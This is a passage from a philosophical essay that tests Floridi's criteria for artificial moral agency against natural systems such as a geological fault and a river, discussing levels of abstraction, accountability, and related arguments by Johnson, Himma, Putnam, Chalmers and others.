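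To make this more precise, she borrows the phrase "indeterminate determinability" from Edmund Husserl. An agent behaves in stable patterns that depend on what kind of thing it is, its history and its surroundings, but it can always depart from those patterns. The San Andreas Fault at Parkfield fits this description quite well. Its earthquakes are similar in size but come at irregular intervals, and the pattern depends on the rock, earlier slips and the motion of the plates. Van Lier would presumably say that the fault doesn't *settle* when it slips. That is surely right, but the irregular pattern doesn't show it, so the reason must be something her description omits.

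### What a moral agent needs besides

A dog that bites a postman has acted, but few people think it has done wrong. Himma therefore distinguishes agents from moral agents, and connects moral agency with being accountable for what one does. He means more by "accountable" than Floridi, who calls a system accountable for any good or evil it is the source of, and *responsible* only if it also had the right intentional states and so deserves praise or blame.

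To be accountable in Himma's stronger sense, a person has to understand what she is doing and be able to deliberate about whether to do it. According to Semler (2025), Himma holds that understanding and deliberation both require consciousness. If Himma is right, nothing without consciousness can be a moral agent, however good or bad its effects are.

The weak point in Himma's argument is the step from deliberation to consciousness. A chess program compares thousands of continuations and chooses the one it rates highest, and someone could call that deliberating. Himma's defenders can reply that the program doesn't understand what it is comparing. But if understanding means only using information appropriately, the program has some of it, and if it means more, they have to explain why the extra part must be conscious. A geological fault doesn't compare anything, so it doesn't deliberate even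 in this loose sense.

Johnson relies on freedom instead. She says that computers have no mental states, and that even if someone could interpret their states as mental, they would still lack an intending to act. In her view, natural objects behave from necessity, and so do computers once people have made and deployed them. In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines*, Tollon describes an argument from Johnson's work with Merel Noorman for why this should matter to morality: there is no point in having rules about how something ought to behave if it can't choose how to behave. This does seem true of earthquakes, since a law against them would make no sense even if it were easy to enforce.

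Tollon objects that the argument makes the question of who is a moral agent depend on the dispute about free will. If the world were deterministic, and determinism ruled out the kind of freedom Johnson has in mind, people would not be moral agents either. One could avoid this by requiring only that rules affect what the agent does. Rules about speeding affect how Alice drives whether or not she has free will. But a program can also follow rules it has been given, so this weaker requirement distinguishes people from geological faults but not from machines.

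### Moral agency without a mind

Floridi counts an agent as a moral agent if and only if it is capable of an action that can cause moral good or evil. In his example of the two systems in the hospital, H kills the patient and W cures her. By this condition, both are moral agents, regardless of which is the machine.

Earthquakes cause great harm, so only the test for agency can keep them from counting as moral agents. But a fault passes that test at the level of a seismologist's record of several centuries, and since it can destroy a town, it is a moral agent at that level.

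Floridi could say that a slip isn't an *action*, but he gives no test for actions separate from his test for agents, and the usual tests mention beliefs or intentions. He could also say that an earthquake is not a *moral* evil. That condition is circular if a moral evil is an evil that a moral agent causes, and a ruined town meets it if a moral evil is serious damage to something that matters. In *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, Floridi and Sanders (2001) use the second definition. They call an action evil if it can damage the welfare of whatever it affects "severely and unnecessarily", and they apply this to natural disasters as well as crimes.

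The absurdity grows when we ask whether the fault is good or evil. Floridi grades moral agents with a threshold function, which turns the values of the observables into a single number, and people decide how high a number they will tolerate. For an email filter, the number could be the percentage of messages it misplaces. If users tolerate 2 per cent, a filter that misplaces 3 messages in 200 is morally good, and one that misplaces 5 in 200 is evil.

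For a fault, the number could be how many buildings it destroys in a century, with a tolerance of zero. A fault that creeps would then be morally good, and one that sticks and slips under a town would be evil. If engineers rebuilt the town so that no earthquake could damage it, the evil fault would become good without changing in any way. Engineers set thresholds for dams and bridges too, but exceeding a threshold doesn't make something an agent.

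### Privileged access, freedom and blame

Floridi gives two replies to the objection that a machine has no intentions. First, the objection assumes privileged access to an agent's mental states, which nobody can guarantee in practice. An explicit level of abstraction limits the analysis to what an observer can see. Second, a consequentialist, who judges conduct by its effects, would still regard human beings as moral agents if they were zombies without feelings or intentions, because they would still increase or reduce welfare.

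Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, answer the first reply by arguing that something hard to detect may still exist and matter. Nobody feels another person's pain, yet pain is central to moral judgement. Much of the vocabulary of morality and law, such as "malice" and "good faith", also refers to states of mind. The hospital's camera may show a nurse giving a patient the wrong drug without showing whether this was murder or a mistake, but a court will try to find out. Floridi can say that this matters only at the later stage of deciding who is responsible, but he still needs some reason to think that the earlier stage is about *moral* agents and not just about causes.

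The problem of access also hardly arises for earthquakes. It can be hard to know what a nurse intended, or whether a machine intends anything, but we have no such difficulty with rock. A consequentialist who counts zombies as moral agents merely because they change people's welfare will have to count geological faults too. The second reply, which defends a wide class of moral agents, therefore makes that class wider than Floridi wants.

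His reply about freedom has a similar weakness. He says that artificial agents are free in the sense that they are non-deterministic and could have acted differently had they chosen differently. He says they could have *chosen* differently because they are interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptive. But in his own method, whether a system is deterministic depends on what the observer records, and a fault looks non-deterministic to anyone who doesn't know the stress on it. LoA2 also includes no definition of choosing, and if any change with several possible outcomes is a choice, then so is the slipping of a fault.

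Floridi takes the objection from responsibility more seriously. He agrees that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a machine, but argues that something can be a moral agent without deserving praise or blame. Requiring moral agents to deserve one or the other, he says, reduces every judgement about how things ought to go to a judgement about who is to blame. Parents correct small children long before the children are responsible for what they do. Search-and-rescue dogs save lives, though for the dogs it is a game. Oedipus tried not to kill his father and is not to blame for doing so, but he is still the source of that evil.

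These examples show convincingly that an agent can do good or evil without deserving praise or blame. They don't show that it can do so without a mind:

| Case | Source of good or evil? | Deserves praise or blame? | Wants or intends anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small child who hits her brother | Yes | Not yet | Yes |
| Rescue dog that finds a climber | Yes | No | Yes |
| Oedipus | Yes | No | Yes |
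| Hospital machine that kills a patient | Yes | No | Disputed |
| River that floods a town | Yes | No | No |

The dog wants to find the person, even if it doesn't know that it is saving a life. Oedipus intended to strike the man on the road, so on Davidson's view he is already an agent in the ordinary sense. The child, the dog and Oedipus can all be accountable in Floridi's sense even if agency requires intentions. Floridi's only example of an agent with no intentions at all is the machine, which is the case under dispute.

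### Raising a river's banks

Floridi himself compares a harmful machine to a river. People may rightly regard the machine as a source of evil and re-engineer it so that it stops causing harm, but he writes that this no more punishes the machine than building higher banks to prevent a flood punishes a river. The comparison illustrates the difference between altering something and blaming it. But it also makes the accountable machine look similar to the river, since both cause harm, people alter both, and neither deserves blame. This leaves unclear why the machine is a moral agent and the river is a hazard.

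At a suitable level, a river has all three properties, so his official answer, which would have to be that it lacks one of them, is wrong. Suppose the observer records heavy rain, floods and the position of the river's bends, but not the height of its bed. The river is interactive because rain can make it rise and it can flood a town. It is autonomous because its bends move slowly across the plain between floods. It is adaptable because one flood may leave silt that raises the bed, so that rain the river once carried away will later flood the town.

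The ways people can correct a harmful machine do not distinguish it from a river, because they show only that it can be changed. Floridi proposes three grades of censure for artificial agents that cause harm: monitoring and modifying them, moving them to a disconnected part of the digital world, and deleting them without a backup. He remarks that anti-virus programs already offer much the same options. People can do all of this to a river by measuring and dredging it, diverting it away from a town, or draining it.

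Johnson has a clearer answer. People create machines intentionally, so a machine carries its designer's intentions into what its user does with it, while a natural river carries nobody's. Johnson thinks that when someone acts with a computer, the designer, the machine and the user should all come under moral scrutiny. On her view, the machine is a moral *entity* but not a moral agent. This distinguishes a hospital machine from a river, but it does so by reference to the people behind the machine, and it would class a canal with the machine.

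Others accept that machines matter morally without calling them agents. Brey (2014) calls anything with moral implications in a network of people and things a "moral factor". Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri distinguish having a moral role from being a moral agent. A device that makes a driver fasten her seat belt and a program that removes racial bias from loan decisions both have moral roles, but neither has to understand safety or justice. A river that runs past a town could have a moral role too. Both terms describe what a machine and a river have in common without implying that either acts.

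The law can give something a status without supposing that it acts. Fourie distinguishes legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the capacity to create or change them by acting. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and human representatives act on its behalf. A newborn baby is also a legal person but can't sign a contract. If machines need a legal status, lawmakers can give them one without first deciding whether they are moral agents.

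The only difference within the machine itself comes from a property that Floridi left out, the ability to change its rule in response to the results of what it does. If the users of a learning email filter begin to want the messages they used to delete, the filter will start letting those messages through. A river will not change course because the people downstream have moved. Engineers can therefore correct the filter either by rewriting it or by changing what counts as success, whereas they can only alter a river directly. This ability is a good reason to group the filter with agents but a poor reason to call it a *moral* agent, since a filter that learns to block whatever a censor wants blocked has it too.

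### Natural, moral and artificial evil

Floridi and Sanders thought that computers had made the traditional division between moral and natural evil incomplete. They ask what kind of evil it is when a monitor restarts in the middle of an operation because its software isn't compatible with another program, and the patient is in greater danger until it is running again. "Technical incident", they say, is just an admission of ignorance. They therefore add artificial evil, and base the three kinds on a classification of agents:

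| | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Person, animal, god | Software virus, robot, email filter |
| Not autonomous | Flood, earthquake | Traffic, inflation, pollution |

An earthquake is an agent in this table. The accompanying definition of "agent" is almost word for word the one that Floridi later called LoA1, so the remark that earthquakes can hardly count as agents reversed a view that he and Sanders had published three years before. They also defined "autonomous" differently in 2001, when an autonomous agent had to have some control over its states and actions, sense its environment and pursue *its own goals* without other agents intervening directly. In the later account, it only has to change state without being prompted. The earlier definition distinguished people from geological faults much more effectively because it included goals.

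In this scheme, moral evil comes from natural autonomous agents who are responsible for it. Natural evil comes from things like floods, and also from people and animals that can't be held directly responsible. Oedipus's killing of his father would therefore be a natural evil, in the same class as an earthquake. Floridi later took Oedipus out of that class by counting him as a moral agent without responsibility. He then needed a reason not to count the earthquake as a moral agent too, and the three properties were supposed to provide it.

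Some would object that artificial evil is only moral evil committed indirectly, since people make the machines. Floridi and Sanders accept this for pollution and traffic, which depend directly on what people do. They think the makers of autonomous programs are more like parents, who may be partly to blame for what a child does but don't normally inherit its guilt. They add that someone who supplies a coin is hardly responsible for the decisions others make by tossing it. That is true of the supplier, but a doctor who tossed the coin to choose a treatment would be responsible for using it, and a hospital that installs an unpredictable program is more like the doctor than the supplier.

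In his later writing, Floridi if anything uses the word "agent" more broadly. Van Lier quotes a 2023 article in which he says programs such as ChatGPT have "liberated agency from intelligence". She replies that such a program produces useful text only with a person who writes the prompt and checks the result, so the agent is the pair, which does have intelligence. Fourie reports that Floridi contrasts the standard view, which requires mental states, with a view of agency as a spectrum that has interactivity at the lower end and autonomy and adaptability in more sophisticated forms. The original requirement that an agent have all three properties was at least meant to exclude a geological fault. On the spectrum, a fault has some agency once someone records the waves that enter and leave it.

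The boundary between natural and moral evil also moves for reasons unrelated to machines. Floridi and Sanders point out that natural evil is whatever evil people neither start nor can prevent, so less evil counts as natural as people become able to prevent more of it. A death from smallpox now would be a moral evil, because somebody would have had to let the disease return. Nobody can prevent earthquakes, so people can be responsible only for their effects. When a school collapses in a moderate earthquake but the well-built houses around it remain standing, parents blame the builders and inspectors.

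The fault is just as much the source of the damage as it would have been a thousand years ago, so in Floridi's sense it would be just as accountable, but that doesn't help the parents. Floridi thinks calling a program accountable is useful because people can then stop searching for a guilty individual and repair or delete the program. But they can repair a program, or strengthen a school, without calling anything a moral agent. Johnson warns that treating computers as independent agents hides the human intentions and actions behind them. Floridi partly answers her by saying that the makers of artificial agents remain responsible for them. A natural fault has no maker, so the only people to question are those who built on it, those who allowed them to, and anyone who pumped water into the rock.

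## Whether the line depends on the level chosen

By Floridi's criteria, a fault is an agent when the description is a seismologist's record of several centuries, but not when the description also includes the stress and the age of the contacts. Menace likewise stops being an agent when the description includes what is inside its matchboxes. One could conclude that one of the two verdicts is wrong in each case, or that "agent" classifies descriptions more than it classifies faults and matchboxes.

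Another possibility is that whether something is an agent depends on the level chosen but is still a matter of fact. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not, in normal amounts, to people, and neither claim is a matter of opinion. "Poisonous" is incomplete until someone says who is eating. Floridi thinks "agent" is similarly incomplete until someone states a level. If he is right, the fault is in fact an agent at the level of the seismologist's record, even though somebody had to choose that level.

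Different descriptions of one thing are usually compatible. Demir (2012), in *Luciano Floridi's Philosophy of Technology*, quotes an example in which Floridi describes Mary as a unique individual, a woman, a human being, an animal, a form of life and a physical body. Each description uses fewer observables than the one before and covers more things, and the last also covers boulders. All six are true of Mary at once, and she is still an animal when someone adds that she is a woman. Menace, however, is no longer adaptable once the contents of its boxes are added to the description, so the choice of level matters much more for "agent" than for "animal".

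Anyone who wants to call something an agent without mentioning a level needs a rule for getting rid of the level:

| Rule: a system is an agent if it is one at ... | Result |
|---|---|
| some level | Almost everything is an agent, including a magnetic knife strip |
| every level | Nothing is, since Alice never changes at a level that records only her date of birth |
| the best level for the purpose | The answer depends on how people rank levels |

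Only the last rule is any use, so Floridi's position depends on the ranking.

### Ranking levels

In *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, Floridi compares his approach to Immanuel Kant's treatment of two old arguments. One seemed to prove that the world had a beginning in time and has limits in space, and the other that it has neither. Kant rejected both conclusions because he thought that time and space belong to the way people experience the world. Floridi similarly thinks that people mistake features of a level for features of the system, and he advises against asking "absolute questions," which don't specify a level. On this view, asking whether a fault is an agent apart from any level makes the same mistake.

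He treats Kant's arguments about freedom differently. He says that every model of a system shows natural causes at work, but that this doesn't disprove freedom in the system itself, so one can remain agnostic. This agnosticism is easier to accept about Alice than about a fault, but it would cover both, since a model of a fault is also only a model.

Floridi denies that any description is acceptable as long as people state its level, and his example of "files-chess" shows why. In this example, a spectator can see which of the eight files, the columns running from one player to the other, each piece is on, but not how far along it. When a rook moves along its file, it seems to stay where it is. Captures seem to happen at random, because two pieces on the same file may or may not be on the same square. A second spectator sees only the ranks, the rows that run across the board. The two spectators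 can reconstruct the whole game by combining their records. If the first had concluded that captures in chess are a matter of luck, the combined records would show that this was wrong.

Floridi therefore thinks people can compare levels by how well they fit together, how fully they use the same data, and how well they explain and predict what a given purpose requires. Elsewhere he also mentions informativeness and elegance. He calls the result pluralism without relativism. It avoids relativism only if these standards can exclude a level chosen to make a geological fault look adaptable.

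For levels to fit together, they have to meet a precise condition. Let *p* state which values a higher level allows, let *q* do the same for a lower level, and let *R* be the relation that links the values at the two levels. The translation of *p* is true of a lower-level value *c* if

there is some *a* such that *R*(*a*, *c*) and *p*(*a*).

The levels are coherent if *q* implies this translation, so that the higher level allows whatever the lower level allows. For a traffic light, the higher level might allow red, amber and green, while the lower level gives the wavelength of the light. If the lower level allowed a blue wavelength, the two levels would be incoherent.

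The seismologist's record describes a still fault that sometimes slips when weak waves arrive and sometimes holds. The friction law describes a fault that slips if the stress is high enough. These two levels are coherent because the record allows every history that the law allows. The descriptions of Menace with its boxes shut and with its boxes open are coherent for the same reason, as are the two levels for the knife strip. Coherence excludes a description that contradicts a more detailed one, but the less detailed descriptions here only leave things out.

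The use of data doesn't exclude the fault's level either, because nobody has recorded the stress on contacts deep underground over several centuries. Prediction looks more promising. After the four games in the earlier example, an observer who thought Menace's three openings equally likely would guess the next one correctly a third of the time. If she looked in the box and saw 3, 5 and 6 beads, she would guess the centre and be right 43 per cent of the time. Someone who knew only that the model fault was not moving and that it slips every 100 years would have one chance in 100 of naming the year of its next slip. Someone who also knew the stress could name the year exactly. Hiding the stress therefore reduces an observer's accuracy much more than hiding the beads does.

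However, this difference arises because Menace's operator draws beads at random, not because Menace learns. If a learning email filter makes no use of chance, someone who can read its code can predict exactly what it will do with each message. Hiding the code therefore removes as much ability to predict as hiding the stress does, yet Floridi considers the filter an agent at the level that hides the code. A standard strict enough to reject the level that hides the fault's stress would also reject the level that hides the filter's code.

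The remaining consideration is purpose, which Floridi illustrates with wine. Someone tasting a wine needs observables such as acidity, sweetness and colour, someone ordering it needs the supplier and the price, and someone storing it needs the serving temperature and the number of bottles left. It would be silly to ask which level is best without saying for what purpose.

Floridi could therefore reject the level at which the fault is described, as he rejected LoA1, because it doesn't help identify the sources of right and wrong conduct. This is probably his best reply, but it works only because everyone already knows that faults do nothing right or wrong, which the three properties were supposed to explain.

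The method's history doesn't help here. Floridi writes that he and Sanders were forced to develop it when they tried to define agents, and *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) has agenthood as its first case study.

 

A set of tools that two people made for one problem may still be good, but how well it fits that problem isn't independent evidence for it.

Pluralism is also a problem when people have to act. A court can't fine a company at one level and acquit it at another. Likewise, answering that a system is a moral agent at one level but not at another doesn't help someone decide whether to treat it as one.

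### No natural levels

Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, attacks the idea that some levels are natural. Floridi had used that word for the levels at which learning software is an agent. If Lucas is right, Floridi can't defend the software's level by calling it natural or dismiss the geological fault's level by calling it contrived.

Floridi had already conceded much of this. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who said that people divide a glass of wine into physics, biology, geology and so on for their own convenience, and that these divisions don't exist in nature. Floridi adds that levels of abstraction don't exist in nature either. He also leaves open why some levels, such as everyday psychology, seem privileged. This gap is awkward because everyday psychology is the level at which Alice, unlike an earthquake, has plans.

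Lucas concludes that LoA2 is too artificial and too simple to be a natural characterisation of morality. According to Demir, Floridi replied that Lucas's chapter rests on serious misunderstandings and is beyond repair. Artificiality is not a serious flaw in a level, since the Celsius scale is artificial and still measures temperature well. The charge that LoA2 is too simple is harder to answer, because a description with only three properties also fits rivers and geological faults.

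Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, accept the method but still hold designers responsible when an agent can change the table that controls it. In their view, a designer would keep strong moral responsibility even for an agent that could modify its table fully and might meet all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions.

This seems right, and it suggests that responsibility doesn't change with the level, even when the verdict on agency does. Suppose an engineer sells a filter that learns to delete messages from hospitals. The filter counts as an agent at the level of a customer who can't read the code, but not at the level of the engineer who wrote it. What she knew and what she could have done to prevent the harm are the same at both levels. Demir reports that the three added a level for society as a whole in a later chapter. That adds another possible verdict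 on the filter, but it doesn't change what the engineer knew.

### Four choices behind a verdict

The dependence on levels may extend beyond Floridi's three properties. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that it affects any reasonable account of agency. They study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and start from four conditions taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before applying each condition, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

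The first choice is where to draw the system's boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, many programs use a random-number generator, which an observer can place inside or outside the boundary. The program behaves unpredictably if the generator is inside, but if it is outside, the random numbers are inputs and the program may respond to them by a fixed rule. Abel and colleagues cite a proof by Nan Jiang that moving the boundary can change important quantities, including which policy is best.

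An observer has to choose which causes to include when deciding whether a system is the source of its actions. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, so the fall is hardly the wall's own action. A bird that flaps its wings seems to be the source of the flapping. But Kenton and colleagues admit that their test depends on the variables in the causal graph, and Abel and colleagues infer that a system can count as an agent under one plausible set of variables but not under another.

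An observer who attributes goals to a system must make a further choice, because it is easy to find a goal that fits the system's behaviour. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of doing so, and a rock might have the goal of being taken for a rock. A reward function that gives zero to every outcome is consistent with any behaviour. To exclude such goals, the observer needs an outside principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help with prediction.

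The engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. If any change in output counts as adapting, a program that always does the same thing in the same situation adapts whenever its situation changes, but if only a change of rule counts, it never adapts. Since an agent has to meet all the conditions, including adaptation, Abel and colleagues conclude that whether something is an agent depends on the frame too. They describe the argument as philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

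The argument about boundaries is weaker than it looks. Barandiaran and colleagues required an agent to produce its own individuality so that no observer would have to supply it. Abel and colleagues keep the individuality condition but drop this requirement. People can draw the line around a walker in different places, but this doesn't show that a bacterium's membrane is where it is because somebody drew it there. Abel and colleagues could answer that using self-production as the test is itself a choice. It is, but a choice can have good reasons behind it, as biologists' choice to classify animals by ancestry rather than by where they live does.

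Abel and colleagues therefore claim more than their argument supports when they call the choice of frame "arbitrary". In physics, a cup on the table of a moving train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Physicists can convert one speed into the other, and observers in both frames agree on whether the cup breaks. Nobody has yet worked out the corresponding conversions for agency, or what observers in all frames would agree on.

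An observer who moves to a lower level by adding observables can't make two different systems alike. Suppose she records whether a system changes its behaviour after people change what that behaviour leads to. The entry is yes for Alice and no for the fault, and also recording every nerve cell and every contact between the rocks would not alter either entry. This difference remains even if the label "adaptable" comes and goes as she adds detail. The difference in how much energy they release also remains, so she still has to decide which differences matter.

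Something similar may be true of learning. Floridi quotes the neuroscientist David Marr, who pointed out that scientists don't describe the temperature of a gas by writing an equation for every particle. A complete list of the particles and their speeds would not include the temperature, but it would determine it. A complete record of Menace's beads likewise doesn't refer to learning, but anyone could work out from it that Menace now loses less often. It would be odd to say that Menace stops learning when someone records it in more detail.

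Choosing a frame seems to require an agent, so the regress that Barandiaran and colleagues raised about boundaries may also arise for frames. That would refute the view that descriptions turn things into agents, but it doesn't affect the more modest view that the word "agent" is incomplete without a frame. On that view, something could be an agent relative to a frame before anyone chose the frame, just as chocolate could poison dogs before anyone had a word for poison.

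### A rock that runs every program

A more radical worry is that, with a clever enough description, one could find any pattern in anything. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them, much like Floridi's transition systems.

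The trick is in the naming. A rock's exact physical state never repeats, since it is always warming, cooling or wearing away a little. Someone who wants the rock to implement a machine that alternates between states A and B can group its states like this:

| Minute | Exact state of the rock | Name for the first machine | Name for the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *r*₁ | A | A |
| 2 | *r*₂ | B | A |
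| 3 | *r*₃ | A | B |
| 4 | *r*₄ | B | B |

The rock alternates under the first set of names and behaves like a machine that changes state every two minutes under the second. A longer list of names would match a longer program. If this is all it takes to implement a program, a rock implements any program, and no description in terms of states could distinguish Alice from a rock.

David Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that a machine's rule also covers what *would* have happened in other circumstances. A machine that alternates between A and B would go to B whenever it was in A. The table names only the four states the rock passed through. If someone had put the rock in the sun, it would have been in a state with no name, and the table doesn't specify what would have come next. Inputs and outputs restrict the naming further, because a machine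 may have to light a lamp when someone presses a button, and a rock won't do that however its states are named.

Chalmers recognised that the requirement about what would have happened is not enough for machines without inputs, because even a clock with a dial could meet it. He therefore also required that a machine's state have several parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system.

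Floridi's observables don't provide this protection by themselves, even though each has a fixed range of values and a statement of what it stands for. The range can be "A or B", and the statement can be "A stands for *r*₁ or *r*₃". Floridi also allows an observable to represent something that exists only in a conceptual model, and he says that the link between a variable and the world has to remain informal.

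He also requires a description to state the system's behaviour, meaning which combinations of values it can realise, and this requirement helps more. For example, each of the four traffic lights at a crossing can be green, but they can't all be green together if they work properly. This claim about what the lights can do also covers moments when nobody is watching. If the rules for changing state are claims of this kind too, the renamed rock fails for the reason Chalmers gave.

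The model fault, however, meets Chalmers's conditions. Its waves and slips are physical events that can be identified without peculiar labels, and its adaptability depends on what it would have done under different waves. Without the strong waves in year 85, the second copy of the fault would have slipped under the weak waves in year 98. The knife strip also meets the conditions, since it would have held the cleaver if nobody had left a hot pan against it. Chalmers's reply therefore rules out agents that exist only because of how events are labelled, but it does not rule out the fault.

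### Acids, speed bumps and power cuts

Some philosophers and sociologists would count the fault as an actor or agent. Bruno Latour, in *Reassembling the Social* (2005), counts as an actor anything that makes a difference to what happens. A speed bump slows drivers much as a police officer would, so a sociologist who studied only the drivers and the police would miss part of the explanation. Jane Bennett, in *Vibrant Matter* (2010), attributes the 2003 power cut that left about 50 million people in North America without electricity to an assemblage of people and things, including the electricity itself. Maria Alvarez and John Hyman, in "Agents and Their Actions" (1998), also accept inanimate agents. An acid that dissolves a piece of metal acts on the metal, although the acid has no intentions.

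These writers deliberately chose something close to LoA1, and it may be a good level for their purposes. Someone investigating a power cut should look at trees as well as managers. But when overgrown trees touched power lines before the 2003 cut, the investigators criticised the company for not trimming them and didn't criticise the trees. If trees and managers are both agents, some difference between them must make criticism appropriate only for the managers. The question about the arsonist and the earthquake then becomes a question about kinds of agent.

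Ordinary language gives the broad view some support. Matthew Lowder and Peter Gordon (2015) tracked people's eye movements as they read sentences about natural forces and about instruments. Readers combined an action verb with a natural force more easily than with an instrument, and in this respect treated natural forces like living things. Lowder and Gordon suggest that many effects psychologists have attributed to the distinction between living and lifeless things may depend instead on whether something seems able to cause events.

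An experiment like this can show how readers group things when they work out who did what, but not that the things in a group have anything else in common. The phrase "the sun rises" doesn't show that the sun goes round the earth either. English also doesn't always group people with earthquakes. "The earthquake destroyed the town" is an ordinary sentence, but "the earthquake deliberately destroyed the town" and "the earthquake carelessly destroyed the town" are strange.
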